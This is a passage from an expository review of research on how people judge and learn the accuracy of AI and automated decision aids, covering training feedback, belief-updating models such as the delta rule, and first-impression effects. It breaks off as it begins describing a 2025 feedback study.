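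A second study gave 248 people all three analogies in turn, each for four loans. Participants were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains (5.1 against 1.7 on a six-point scale), but relied on the system equally with both. This suggests that the choice among these three analogies made no clear difference. The researchers say the study also confirms that analogies don't help, but it couldn't test that, because every participant had an analogy for every loan.

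### Good enough for what?

A person who understands a score still has to decide whether it is good enough. In *How Good is 85%?*, Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015) asked 50 people about imaginary systems, including a burglar alarm, an electricity monitor that identifies appliances, and an app for locating colleagues at work. Each system had 16 versions with different error rates. The survey gave the errors as counts, such as eight of the ten times someone used the clothes dryer, because earlier research suggested people reason better with counts than with percentages.

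The researchers varied recall, the share of real events that the system catches, and precision, the share of its alerts that are genuine. They estimated how much weight people gave each when judging whether a system's accuracy was acceptable. People gave precision 42% of the weight and recall 58% when a burglar alarm sent its owner a text message. They gave precision 53% when the same alarm called the police.

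An alarm that detects ten out of ten strangers but also raises ten false alarms has 100% recall and 50% precision. One that detects five of the ten and raises no false alarms has 50% recall and 100% precision. Both have an F1 score, the usual combined measure, of 67%. Kay and colleagues' weights give the first alarm a score of 75% and the second 67% if the alarm sends a text, but 69% and 72% if it calls the police. People would therefore prefer the first alarm for sending a text and the second for calling the police. The preference in the police case is slight, and the data there are also compatible with equal weights for precision and recall.

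The survey left out overall accuracy because that figure includes every time an alarm correctly stays silent, which hardly interests the owner. If one visitor in a hundred is a stranger, an alarm that never goes off is right 99% of the time, so someone who reads "99% accurate" on the box can't tell whether the alarm detects strangers.

Hypothetical figures may also lead people to judge a system too harshly. In a second survey, 22 people rated weather apps they already used and then rated imaginary versions with stated error rates. They found the real apps' accuracy more acceptable than that of equally accurate imaginary ones, and they were less sensitive to differences in accuracy among the real apps. People may forgive mistakes more easily in daily use than in a hypothetical case, or those who couldn't tolerate an app's mistakes may have already deleted it.

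## Seeing the true answers in training, then judging without them

People often see the right answers only at first. Someone with a new spam filter may read everything in the spam folder for a week and hardly open it afterwards. A hospital may test a model on old cases with known diagnoses before using it on new patients. People then have to apply what they learned from those answers to cases where they don't have them.

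### What practice can teach

Practice with outcome feedback can teach people how often a model is right overall. Someone who sees a model get 35 of 50 practice cases right can estimate its accuracy at 70% from then on, without looking at its new predictions.

Feedback can also teach people how to use the response scale. Someone who estimates 65% from a plot and is then told that the true figure was 75% may learn to give similar plots higher estimates.

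Finally, people can learn where the model goes wrong, for example that it miscounts crowds. They then know when to check a prediction, and they can adjust their estimate of its accuracy if the new cases include more crowds than the old ones did.

These lessons don't all survive the same changes:

| What the person learned | New cases of the same kind | More hard cases than in practice | A different model |
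|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of success | Useful | Estimate too high | Misleading if the accuracy differs |
| Use of the scale | Useful | Useful | Useful if the display is similar |
| Which cases fail | Useful | Useful | Useful if the mistakes are similar |

Several studies measure learning by asking people to predict, case by case, whether the model will be right. The score is a poor guide to perceived accuracy. Suppose a model is right in a share a of cases, and a person predicts success in a share q of them but has no idea which ones will fail. On average, the share of the person's predictions that come true is

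qa + (1 − q)(1 − a).

If a model is 70% accurate, someone who knows this and predicts failure for a random 30% of cases will score 58% on average. Someone who thinks the model never fails will predict success every time and score 70%, despite overestimating its accuracy by 30 points. The measure of perceived accuracy is therefore q, the share of cases in which people expect the model to be right, rather than the score.

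### Training in the two visual studies

Both experiments on judging accuracy from plots included some training. Grossmann and colleagues started with a tutorial plot of handwritten digits and told all participants how close their estimate was. The participants then judged plots of clothing and animals, which came from other models, with no further feedback. Knowing how often a model got digits right, or which digits it confused, did not help with these plots, so participants could learn little from the tutorial except how to use the scale.

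People can't learn much about their habitual error from a single result. A person may guess too low on one plot because they always guess low, or because they looked at an unrepresentative part of it. Suppose habitual errors vary across people around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each person's single estimates vary around their habitual error with a standard deviation of 10. The best estimate of someone's habitual error after one result is then the error they made multiplied by 5²/(5² + 10²), or 0.2. A person who was 10 points too low in one tutorial should raise later estimates by only 2 points. If they were 10 points too low on average over eight tutorials, they should raise them by almost 7.

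The correction could even make some estimates worse, because participants overrated weak models and underrated strong ones. Someone who learned that their estimates for a strong model were too low, and then raised all their estimates, would overrate weak models even more.

Yang and colleagues showed their participants eight example plots at four levels of accuracy. The plots contained only coloured dots, and without examples a newcomer can't know how much mixing of colours corresponds to an accuracy of 60%. Each participant also did 28 practice trials over the course of the experiment, but never saw the true accuracy afterwards. Participants could therefore get comfortable with the headset and controls, but couldn't learn from the practice whether their estimates were too high or too low.

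Neither experiment had a comparison group without the training, so neither can show how much the training helped, if at all. People still compressed their estimates toward the middle after the digit tutorial, but they might have done much worse without it, or just as well.

Grossmann and colleagues could easily have added a comparison by showing everyone the tutorial plot and giving only half of them the result, but they would have needed more people. If single estimates have a standard deviation of 13 points, as they did in one of the groups that judged labels for jackets and laptops, a study needs about 106 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the average. Grossmann and colleagues had 72 people in total, although each person judged six plots, which would have reduced the number needed somewhat.

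An even more informative study would give people feedback on several practice models of different accuracies, then test them on models with new accuracies. If people had learned to use the scale, their errors should shrink at every accuracy level. If they had only learned the usual success rate, their estimates should move toward the average of the practice models, which would make the compression worse.

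### Predicting what a baseball classifier will say

*Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people get better at predicting when an image classifier will be right after one practice session with feedback. The classifier decided whether a picture was related to baseball, and most of the unrelated pictures showed other sports.

The 149 participants went through three blocks of 20 pictures. For each picture, they gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's answer, and then learned what it was. In every block, the classifier labeled 14 pictures correctly and six incorrectly. About half of the participants saw only the picture they were judging. In the last two blocks, the others also saw the four pictures that the classifier's network treated as most similar to it.

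| Average number of correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture alone | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Picture with four similar ones from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting that the classifier is right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

People who saw only the picture did slightly better after the first block, but they never reached the 14 they would have scored by trusting the classifier every time. They classified about 98% of the pictures correctly themselves, but they couldn't tell which ones the classifier would get wrong.

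Their small gain may not reflect any insight into which pictures would fail, because they could have achieved it just by predicting fewer failures. By the formula above, someone who guesses at random which pictures will fail gets 12.0 right on average if they predict success for 75% of them, and 13.4 if they predict success for about 93%. If people did predict fewer failures, their implied estimate of the classifier's accuracy moved away from the true 70%. Glasgow and colleagues report the scores but not how often people expected the classifier to be right, so we can't tell whether this happened.

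The design doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either, because everyone received it on every picture. Some of the gain after the first block may have come from familiarity with the task or from easier pictures. The researchers varied the order of the second and third blocks between participants, but everyone started with the same block. The later blocks used new pictures with the same classifier, but feedback continued to the end, so the study didn't test how well people judged without it.

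The similar pictures helped. By the last block, the people who saw them were clearly ahead of the others, by 1.5 pictures. They did better when the similar pictures belonged to the category the classifier was going to choose. But their average of 14.3 was only about one and a half standard errors above what they would have scored by always trusting the classifier.

The extra pictures also made participants' own answers less accurate. They were 98.9% correct in the first block, 92.4% in the second and 93.4% in the third. Once feedback stops, people can check a prediction only against their own answer, so a display that makes them worse at the task could also make them worse at judging the model's accuracy.

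The written comments suggest that some people did learn something. One participant had expected bats and gloves to matter most but came to think the field and uniforms mattered more. Another wrote that only their confusion had changed during the experiment.

### Fifty practice images, then fifty without answers

The most relevant experiment is a small one from *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018). It used a visual question answering (VQA) model, which takes a photograph and a question about it and picks one of 1,000 possible answers.

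An earlier version of the paper, *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), reports what people expected before they had seen the model at work. In the study, 88 people looked at photographs and questions and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. They expected it to succeed 75% of the time, but it succeeded only 62% of the time. They were especially optimistic about counting, which such models did badly at the time.

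They also had little idea which questions the model would get wrong. The published averages imply that people expected success on 79% of the questions the model answered correctly and on 70% of those it got wrong. A person who couldn't tell the two groups apart would have had the same percentage for both.

The training experiment used seven common questions, such as "Is it raining?" and "How many people are there?" Each participant saw one question with 100 photographs. During the first 50, people in the feedback group learned after every prediction whether the model had been right, and saw a running score. The other group went through the same 50 without this feedback. Both groups then judged the same model on 50 new photographs, with no feedback.

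In the test, people without training correctly predicted success or failure 62.7% of the time. People who had received feedback were right 75.8% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right 58.3% of the time.

The 2017 version gives the same scores and reports 28 people across two tasks, each with and without feedback, which means seven people per group if they were evenly divided. Even if every prediction had been independent, the 13-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and differences in skill between people make the true uncertainty larger. Feedback very likely helped, but the 13-point estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

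It is less clear what people learned from the feedback. Each person saw only one question, so they could learn how often the model got it right and always predict the more common result. Suppose, with invented rates, that the model was right 80% of the time on four of the questions and 29% of the time on the other three. Its overall accuracy would be 58%, but people who always predicted the more common result for their question would be right 76% of the time, even with no idea which photographs were difficult. So 58% may be too easy a standard.

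Some evidence suggests that people learned more than this. The researchers also trained a neural network on about 81,000 examples to predict the model's failures from the question and the photograph. It scored 65% on the same test. The network could presumably learn the model's failure rate for each question, so people who scored 76% had probably noticed something about the photographs as well.

A harder task, given to other participants, provides stronger evidence. They had to name the model's exact answer to questions paired with random photographs, so most of the questions didn't make sense for the photograph shown. People without feedback got 21% right, and people with feedback got 51%. Always giving the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%, so knowing those answers can't explain the whole gain.

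Some of the improvement resembles learning to use a response scale. People who saw "What time is it?" learned that the model tends to answer "daytime" rather than give a clock time. Others learned that it answers that it isn't raining whatever the photograph shows. With crowds, people noticed that the model's answers are based on the general look of the scene rather than a careful count.

In another version of the naming task, easier practice led to lower test scores. Some people practised on single photographs, and others on groups of 4 to 16 photographs for which the model had given the same answer. During practice, those who saw groups named the model's answer correctly 69% of the time, compared with 49% for those who saw single photographs. When both were tested on single photographs, those who had practised on groups scored 42% and the others 51%. The researchers suggest that looking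 for what the pictures in a group had in common kept people from noticing details of individual photographs. A good practice score is therefore weak evidence that someone is ready to judge without answers.

Showing people the model's confidence, or a map of the parts of the photograph it used, made no clear difference in either task.

The experiment shows that feedback can help people tell where a model will fail on new cases. Whether it also corrected their optimism is unknown, because the researchers don't report how often trained people expected the model to succeed. They report this only for people who had never seen the model's results.

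*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) suggests that feedback helps only when there is a consistent pattern to learn. People used explanations to predict an AI system's decisions, first in 20 practice trials with feedback and then in 20 trials without it. The explanations were fully correct for one group and 85%, 70% or 55% correct for the others. Only the people with fully correct explanations did better than chance, and they were ahead of the other groups within the first several practice trials. The other groups got the same feedback but learned almost nothing from it, even when 85% of the explanations were correct. The experiment had no group without feedback, and it tested whether people could predict the system's decisions, not whether they knew how often those decisions were right.

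### People who knew the score and ignored it

Feedback can lead people to estimate a model's accuracy correctly without changing what they do. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides of terrain, each shown for three quarters of a second. About half the slides contained a soldier. An automated aid also judged every slide, but the students saw its answer only after giving their own.

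Before such a task, students knew that the aid was not perfect, but they predicted that it would make an average of only 14 errors in 200 slides, an accuracy of 93%. Students who were going to see a previous participant's answers instead of the aid's expected 46 errors, an accuracy of 77%.

After the last slide, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. They then chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the aid's. The reward was 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

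These students did not need to estimate the aid's accuracy, because they had just read both error counts. In one of the experiments, nearly a quarter of the participants said they made their choice because they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt obliged to rely on their own work, and one wrote that this seemed "more 'fair'". Many may have wanted to earn their lunch through their own work.

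More feedback did make some difference. The report mentions a follow-up experiment from 2000, which also measured reliance. Students were less likely to reject the aid when they received feedback on its superior performance, whether after every slide, at the end, or both.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies with the same kind of task. Students started out thinking the aid was reliable but came to distrust it after watching it make errors, even when it was reliable. This did not happen when they were told why the aid might err. However, the explanation raised trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve it, so people also need to be told how often a model fails.

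### Feedback that never stops

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiment on outcome feedback, in which 1,511 people did a version of the speed-dating task. Participants first estimated on their own the chance of a second date for each of 12 couples. They then went through the same couples again, saw the prediction of a model that was about 79% accurate, and could revise their answers. After each revision, half of the groups learned the true outcome, and this feedback was never withdrawn. Some groups also saw which facts had influenced the model, either in general or for that couple.

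The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

(initial answer − final answer)/(initial answer − model's answer).

If a person's first estimate is 40%, the model's is 80% and the person then moves to 60%, the weight is 0.5. Moving to 80% gives a weight of 1, and moving to 90% gives 1.25. Moving away from the model's estimate, to 30%, gives −0.25.

Ahn and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with people from two different recruitment websites. Outcome feedback raised the weight by about 0.3 standard deviations both times. Explanations had smaller effects that were not robust. Feedback reduced the errors in people's final answers by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first run and 0.05 in the second, where the effect was not statistically significant.

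Feedback also made people's responses more extreme. They went past the model's answer in 21% of cases with feedback and 8% without it, and moved away from it in 7% of cases with feedback and 3% without it. The researchers see this as too much trust in some cases and too little in others, and think it explains why relying more on the model helped so little.

People may also have gone past the model's answer for a reason that has more to do with the response scale than with trust. Every outcome was either yes or no, so people who saw the outcomes may have decided to answer closer to 0% or 100%. If a second date has a 70% chance, answering 70% gives an average error of 0.42 on the researchers' measure, while answering 100% gives 0.30. People's improvement grew with the weight of advice until the weight reached about 2, well past the model's answer. But the bonus payments used squared errors,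 which are lowest on average in this example when people answer 70%, so going to the extreme would have cost them money.

Feedback continued until the end of the experiment, so we can't tell whether its effects would have lasted. The experiment also didn't collect estimates of the model's accuracy, so we can't tell whether people followed the model more because they thought it was more accurate or because they had learned how often they were wrong.

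*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared people's reliance on AI assistants with and without feedback. The assistants had been helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two in earlier conversations. When people got feedback after each conversation, their reliance on the three kinds of assistant diverged. In an otherwise identical experiment without feedback, reliance showed no systematic change over the conversations, and all three kinds were still highly persuasive at the end. The study measured persuasion and changes in people's confidence in their answers. Like the work of Ahn and colleagues, it therefore concerns reliance and does not show whether feedback improves estimates of accuracy.

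### When the cases or the model change

Even people who learn a model's accuracy perfectly in practice can misjudge it later if the practice cases were unusual. Glasgow and colleagues' baseball classifier was more than 90% accurate on its full collection of pictures, but they chose the pictures for the experiment so that it would be right on 70% of them. A participant who learned that 70% figure and then used the classifier on ordinary pictures would underestimate its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Training users on a selection of interesting failures carries the same risk. The remedy is to let people practise on a random sample or tell them how common such failures are in normal use.

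No experiment described here properly tests what happens when the model changes. In the 2017 version of their paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention informal studies in which people's ability to predict one question-answering model carried over to another, but they give no figures. This is plausible for two models trained on the same data, since they may well have learned the same tendencies, such as answering that it isn't raining. But it is little evidence that people could predict a new version that had gained an ability, such as counting.

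They recommend a short period of practice with every major update, which would take users little time. People took about ten minutes to predict success or failure for all 100 photographs, so the 50 with feedback took roughly five minutes.

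## How the estimate moves when every result is shown

People who use a model every day often find out soon afterwards whether it was right, so they can adjust their estimate each time. Hutchinson and colleagues tracked this adjustment after each result in the ship experiments published in 2022. In most versions, the aid's accuracy changed during the experiment, and nobody told the students when.

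### Eight versions of the same aid

The researchers recruited 260 students at the University of Western Australia and kept 240, after removing those who didn't seem to take the estimates seriously. For each ship, students used a set of rules to pick one of six types and rated their confidence. They then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The next screen showed the correct type, the student's own answer and the aid's answer, so students never had to judge for themselves whether the aid had made a mistake. On the same screen, they estimated how likely the aid was to be right about the next ship.

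| Experiment and condition | Ships 1–40 | Ships 41–80 | Ships 81–120 | Ships 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high | 90% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1, low | 60% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 2, constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2, start high | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| 2, start low | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| 3, large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| 3, medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 3, small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

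Some students in the third experiment read at the start that the aid had been 90% accurate in the past, while the other students got no figure. The 90% figure held for 120 of the 160 ships seen by the students who read it.

On average, estimates moved toward the aid's true accuracy but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. Students who had experienced a period of low accuracy also gave lower estimates once accuracy was high again. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar adjustment in a simulated X-ray task that Pop and colleagues ran in 2015. The aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 80%, rose from 60% to 80%, or stayed at 80%. People's estimates followed these changes, and those who expected more of automation reacted more strongly.

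The ship experiments also showed a strong recency effect, meaning that the latest result carried extra weight. Students gave clearly higher estimates just after the aid had been right than just after it had been wrong. This did not help them predict whether the aid would be right about the next ship. In the last ten blocks of the first experiment, the aid was right about exactly six of every eight ships. Within such a block, its chance of being right next was 5/7 (71%) after a success and 6/7 (86%) after a failure, so a student who had noticed the pattern would have raised their estimate after a failure. But nobody had told the students about the fixed numbers, and outside an experiment a failure is more likely to mean that something has gone wrong with the model.

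### One failure under two rules

Strickland and colleagues tried to find the rule that people follow when they adjust their estimates. The best-known candidate is the delta rule, in which a person moves their estimate part of the way toward the latest result:

V ← V + α(outcome − V).

V is the current estimate, and the outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. With α = 0.1 and an estimate of 90%, a failure lowers the estimate by 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 points, to 81%, while a success raises it by 1 point. After the failure, it takes about six successes in a row to get back to 90%. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the movements balance, with nine rises of 1 point for every fall of 9.

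The beta-binomial rule describes someone who believes that the aid has a single, unchanging accuracy and counts every result equally. Their estimate is

(p + successes)/(p + q + successes + failures),

where p and q express what they believed beforehand, as if they had already seen p successes and q failures. A person who starts with a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy as equally likely, has p = q = 1. After 36 successes in 40, their estimate is 37/42, or 88%. One more failure makes it 37/43, or 86%. The failure that cost 9 points under the delta rule costs only 2 here.

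The beta-binomial rule is a delta rule with a shrinking learning rate. The rate is 1/43 for the failure in this example and less than 1/160 after 160 ships, so each new result counts for less. The ordinary delta rule keeps the rate constant, so the latest result has a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. With α = 0.1, the last ten results make up 65% of the weight, whether the person has seen 20 ships or 2,000.

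### Two speeds, memories and change points

With a single learning rate, an estimate can either react quickly to change or stay steady. The two-speed delta rule (Strickland and colleagues call it "two-kernel") avoids this trade-off by keeping two estimates, one with a low learning rate and one with a high rate. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed.

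In the first experiment, students whose aid started at 90% had average fitted values of 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 31 points for the threshold. With these values, if both estimates start at 90%, one failure lowers the slow estimate to 87% and the fast one to 59%. The gap of 29 points is below the threshold, so the person reports the slow estimate, 87%. A second failure lowers the estimates to 85% and 38%. The gap is now above the threshold, so the person reports the fast estimate, 38%. A success then brings the gap back below the threshold, and the person reports 85%. Individual students had different values, so few of them would have given exactly these answers.

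In memory-sampling models, people don't keep a running estimate. They recall something that happened and answer from that. Strickland and colleagues tried three versions:

- The person recalls one earlier result, more often a recent one, or their initial belief. This gives the same answers as the delta rule on average, but single answers jump around.
- The person uses either the latest result or the average of everything so far.
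- The person looks for earlier moments when the last few results were the same as now, and uses what happened next.

Gallistel and colleagues proposed the "if it ain't broke" model in 2014. In this model, people keep their estimate until the evidence against it becomes strong. They then consider whether the aid has changed, and if they decide it has, they count only the results since the change. They can also decide later that the aid had not changed after all.

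Suppose a student has seen 36 successes in 40, and the aid then gets five of the next ten ships wrong. An aid that is right 90% of the time would do that badly in only about one of every 600 sets of ten ships. Under this model, the student could drop the first 40 results and immediately lower the estimate to about 50%, whereas the beta-binomial rule would still give 81%.

### Which rule fits, and for whom

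Strickland and colleagues fitted these seven rules, plus one in which people never update, to each student's answers separately. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rises when a rule fits badly or has more adjustable parameters, so lower is better. They then added up the scores in each condition.

The two-speed delta rule had the best total in seven of the eight conditions, beating the ordinary delta rule by 87 to 449 points and the beta-binomial rule by 376 to 2,645. In the first experiment's high condition, its lead over the ordinary delta rule was 342 points, or about 11 points for each of the roughly 30 students. For a single person, a difference of 10 points corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1.

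In the remaining condition, which started low, the version with one recalled result was best by 515 points. Without one student who gave unusual answers, the two-speed rule was best there too, so the totals are an unreliable guide to what most people do.

The ordinary delta rule fitted fairly well, but no single learning rate could reproduce both the students' reactions to the latest result and the slower trend across blocks. The fitted rate underpredicted the reactions, and a higher rate fitted the trend worse. The beta-binomial rule fitted badly because it has no recency effect. In the constant and small-drop conditions, it scored worse than a model with no learning.

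The fitted learning rates suggest how far estimates lagged behind the aid's accuracy. In the second experiment, the average slow rate was 0.03 for students whose aid started at 95% and 0.01 for those whose aid started at 55%. Over 40 ships, a rate of 0.03 closes about 70% of the gap between estimate and truth, while a rate of 0.01 closes only a third. The aid's accuracy in these conditions jumped by 40 points every 40 ships, so a slow estimate that was correct before one jump would still be 12 points off at the higher rate, or 27 at the lower, when the next jump came. Students' actual answers probably lagged less, because the fast estimate sometimes replaced the slow one.

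The fast rates indicate the size of the recency effect. They averaged 0.31 to 0.44 in six conditions, so one failure would cut the fast estimate by about a third or more. They were only 0.11 in the medium-drop condition and 0.21 in the small-drop condition.

Students differed a great deal. One rule was clearly best for 83% of them, but it was not the same rule for everyone:

| Condition | Two-speed delta rule | "If it ain't broke" | No updating |
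|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high | 42% | 9% | 21% |
| 1, low | 37% | 19% | 30% |
| 2, constant | 26% | 4% | 13% |
| 2, start high | 37% | 37% | 7% |
| 2, start low | 22% | 13% | 17% |
| 3, large drop | 17% | 17% | 4% |
| 3, medium drop | 48% | 9% | 26% |
| 3, small drop | 21% | 11% | 47% |

The percentages are shares of the students with a clear result, and most of the others followed the ordinary delta rule or a memory-sampling model. Even the two-speed rule described fewer than half of the students in every group. The "if it ain't broke" model did best in the condition that started at 95%, describing 37% of these students, compared with only 13% in the condition that started at 55%. The aid's accuracy changed just as much in both conditions, so the size of the changes can't explain the model's success. Almost half of the students in the small-drop condition seemed not to update. Some may have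 been inattentive, but a student who believed the stated 90% and never changed that estimate would have been exactly right for three quarters of the ships.

Strickland and colleagues also allowed for people who distort proportions according to the log-odds curve, and the two-speed rule still did better. The slider is a more serious worry, because it went back to 50 before every answer and students had to move it each time. In Gallistel and colleagues' experiment it stayed at the previous answer, which made it easy to leave the estimate unchanged. This difference may explain some of the disagreement about whether people adjust gradually or in steps.

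### Answers that don't move

In a more recent experiment, people often left their estimate unchanged after seeing a result. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who used AI help for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. They did ten trials of each task. After every trial, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of trials, the new estimate was the same as the previous one.

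An earlier analysis of the same data compared people's estimates with a version of the beta-binomial rule and found that they moved only about half as far as they should. Biswas and colleagues show that this average combines many estimates that didn't change with fewer that changed a lot. Among the estimates that changed, the slope against the rule was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from it.

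This fits the "if it ain't broke" model, but rounding could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and gives that belief as much weight as ten results. Under the beta-binomial rule, a success should raise the estimate to 82% and a failure lower it to 73%. If the person answers in multiples of five, they would still report 80% after the success but 75% after the failure, even if their belief changed both times. The slope of 0.95 also leaves out every case in which people should have changed their estimate and didn't, so it does not show that they learn almost perfectly. Biswas and colleagues make both points themselves.

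### Learning what the model's confidence means

All these rules give the same estimate for every prediction, but people can also learn which predictions to believe. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was most common. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time. After each of 50 trials, participants learned whether their judgement was correct.

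People went from 55–62% correct in the first ten trials to 86–88% in the last ten, whether the AI's confidence was sensible, too high or too low. When the AI was right more often at low confidence than at high confidence, people went from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them were still at or below 60% correct in the last 20 trials.

Li and Steyvers describe this with a delta rule that adjusts the person's overall trust in the AI and the weight they give its confidence. Each has separate learning rates for the AI's successes and failures. The rule predicted 75% of people's judgements. According to the fitted values, people initially believed the AI was right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. That was too high for the overconfident AI, which was almost always wrong at that level, and too low for the underconfident one, which was almost always right.

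A person with only one overall estimate could not have done better than chance in this task, because knowing that 50% of the predictions are right doesn't help them tell which ones are.

### The price of reacting quickly

With a fixed learning rate, an estimate never settles down. Each new result moves it, even if the model's accuracy has been the same for years. If results are independent and the model is right with probability p, the estimate keeps varying around p with a standard deviation of

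√(p(1 − p) × α/(2 − α)).

This is the standard error of a count of (2 − α)/α predictions, which is 19 predictions when α = 0.1. After a thousand results, someone who follows the delta rule at this rate is about as uncertain as someone who has counted only 19.

| Learning rate | Standard deviation of the estimate at a constant 75% | Results needed to close half of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5 points | 23 |
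| 0.1 | 10 points | 7 |
| 0.35 | 20 points | 2 |

Under the beta-binomial rule, the standard deviation would be about 3 points after 160 results and keep falling. This rule is clearly better for a model that never changes.

Counting every result equally works much worse when the model's accuracy changes. In the medium drop, accuracy goes from 90% to 50% for 40 ships. A person who counts every result equally, starting from a uniform prior, would still say 70% after those 40 ships, and 80% after another 80 ships at 90%. Someone with a learning rate of 0.1 would be right on average both times, which is worth the fluctuation of about 12 percentage points either way the first time and 7 the second.

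For a small change, however, such as a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70%, a learning rate of 0.1 adds a fluctuation of 10 points, twice the size of the change itself. The consequences of each kind of error also matter. A ship operator who relies too long on a failing aid may miss a hostile vessel, while one who doubts a good aid only loses time checking. The operator may therefore reasonably react to a couple of failures that would mean little to someone using a film recommender.

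In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to notice small drops in an aid's accuracy. Sixty people inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time in training. Its accuracy then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. People checked the aid's outputs themselves and pressed a button if they thought it had become worse.

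After 20 screens, only about 14% of people would have reported even a 10-point drop, according to the fitted curves. After 100 screens, the curves give these rates for a typical participant:

| True drop | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy had to drop by 4.6 points for half of people to report a problem when the aid had started at 90%, but by only 2.5 points when it had started at 75%. They think a good start makes people dismiss early mistakes as chance. However, people with the 90% aid were better at telling a real drop from none, as they should have been, because a good aid makes few mistakes, so extra ones stand out more clearly from chance. Almost a third of people with the 75% aid would have reported a drop when there wasn't one, so their lower figure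 doesn't mean they were better at noticing a drop of 2.5 points.

### When the first results count for more

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found that people who knew the subject thought better of a model that got worse than of one that improved, the opposite of what a recency effect would produce. They showed participants 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a label and a highlighted area that supposedly explained it. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong, an accuracy of 47.5%. Some people saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. The analysis covered 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology for at least a year.

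At the end, everyone estimated the system's accuracy. The entomologists gave much higher estimates if they had seen the correct labels first. Novices overestimated its accuracy whichever order they saw, probably because they couldn't spot the mistakes.

Someone who followed the delta rule with α = 0.1, starting at 50%, would end at about 10% after seeing the correct labels first and at 87% after seeing the wrong ones first. Someone who counted all results equally would end at 48% in either order. A lower learning rate would shrink the gap between the two orders but couldn't reverse it, because a fixed rate always gives later results more weight than earlier ones.

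The entomologists' comments suggest that many noticed the change. Of the 28 who saw correct labels first, 21 wrote that their trust had fallen. Of the 27 who saw wrong labels first, only eight wrote that it had risen, and 11 said they had never trusted the system. One of them noticed the improvement but still took the earlier mistakes, which they called "too scandalous", as evidence that the system didn't understand insects.

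The ship students were estimating the next result, while the entomologists were estimating overall accuracy, so only the ship students had good reason to give recent results more weight. This difference can explain why the entomologists showed no recency effect, but not why the early labels counted more.

A likelier reason is that nobody told the entomologists which labels were right. After 21 bad labels, a person may doubt a correct one and count it as another mistake, especially if the butterfly is hard to identify, while someone who has seen 19 good labels may accept a wrong one. The ship students saw the correct answer every time, so a first impression could not change which labels they counted as mistakes. The entomologists rated their confidence in every label, so this explanation can be tested. If it is right, those who saw the wrong labels first should have given lower ratings to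 the same correct labels.

First impressions can also affect decisions. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that in a later study by Nourani's group (2021), people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated the system. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which tested whether debugging an AI system helps people rely on it appropriately, warns that showing people a system's weaknesses may lead them to rely on it too little. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing new users a mixture of correct and incorrect predictions first, which is sensible as long as the mixture matches the model's real accuracy.

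### Trust that did not follow the results

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) found that first impressions of an aid still affected trust when people received immediate feedback. This suggests that missing answers aren't the only reason first impressions last. Eighty crowd workers judged whether pictures contained more orange or more blue, with an aid recommending an answer each time. The colors were split 51 to 49. Over 300 pictures, the aid's accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, in steps of 10 points.

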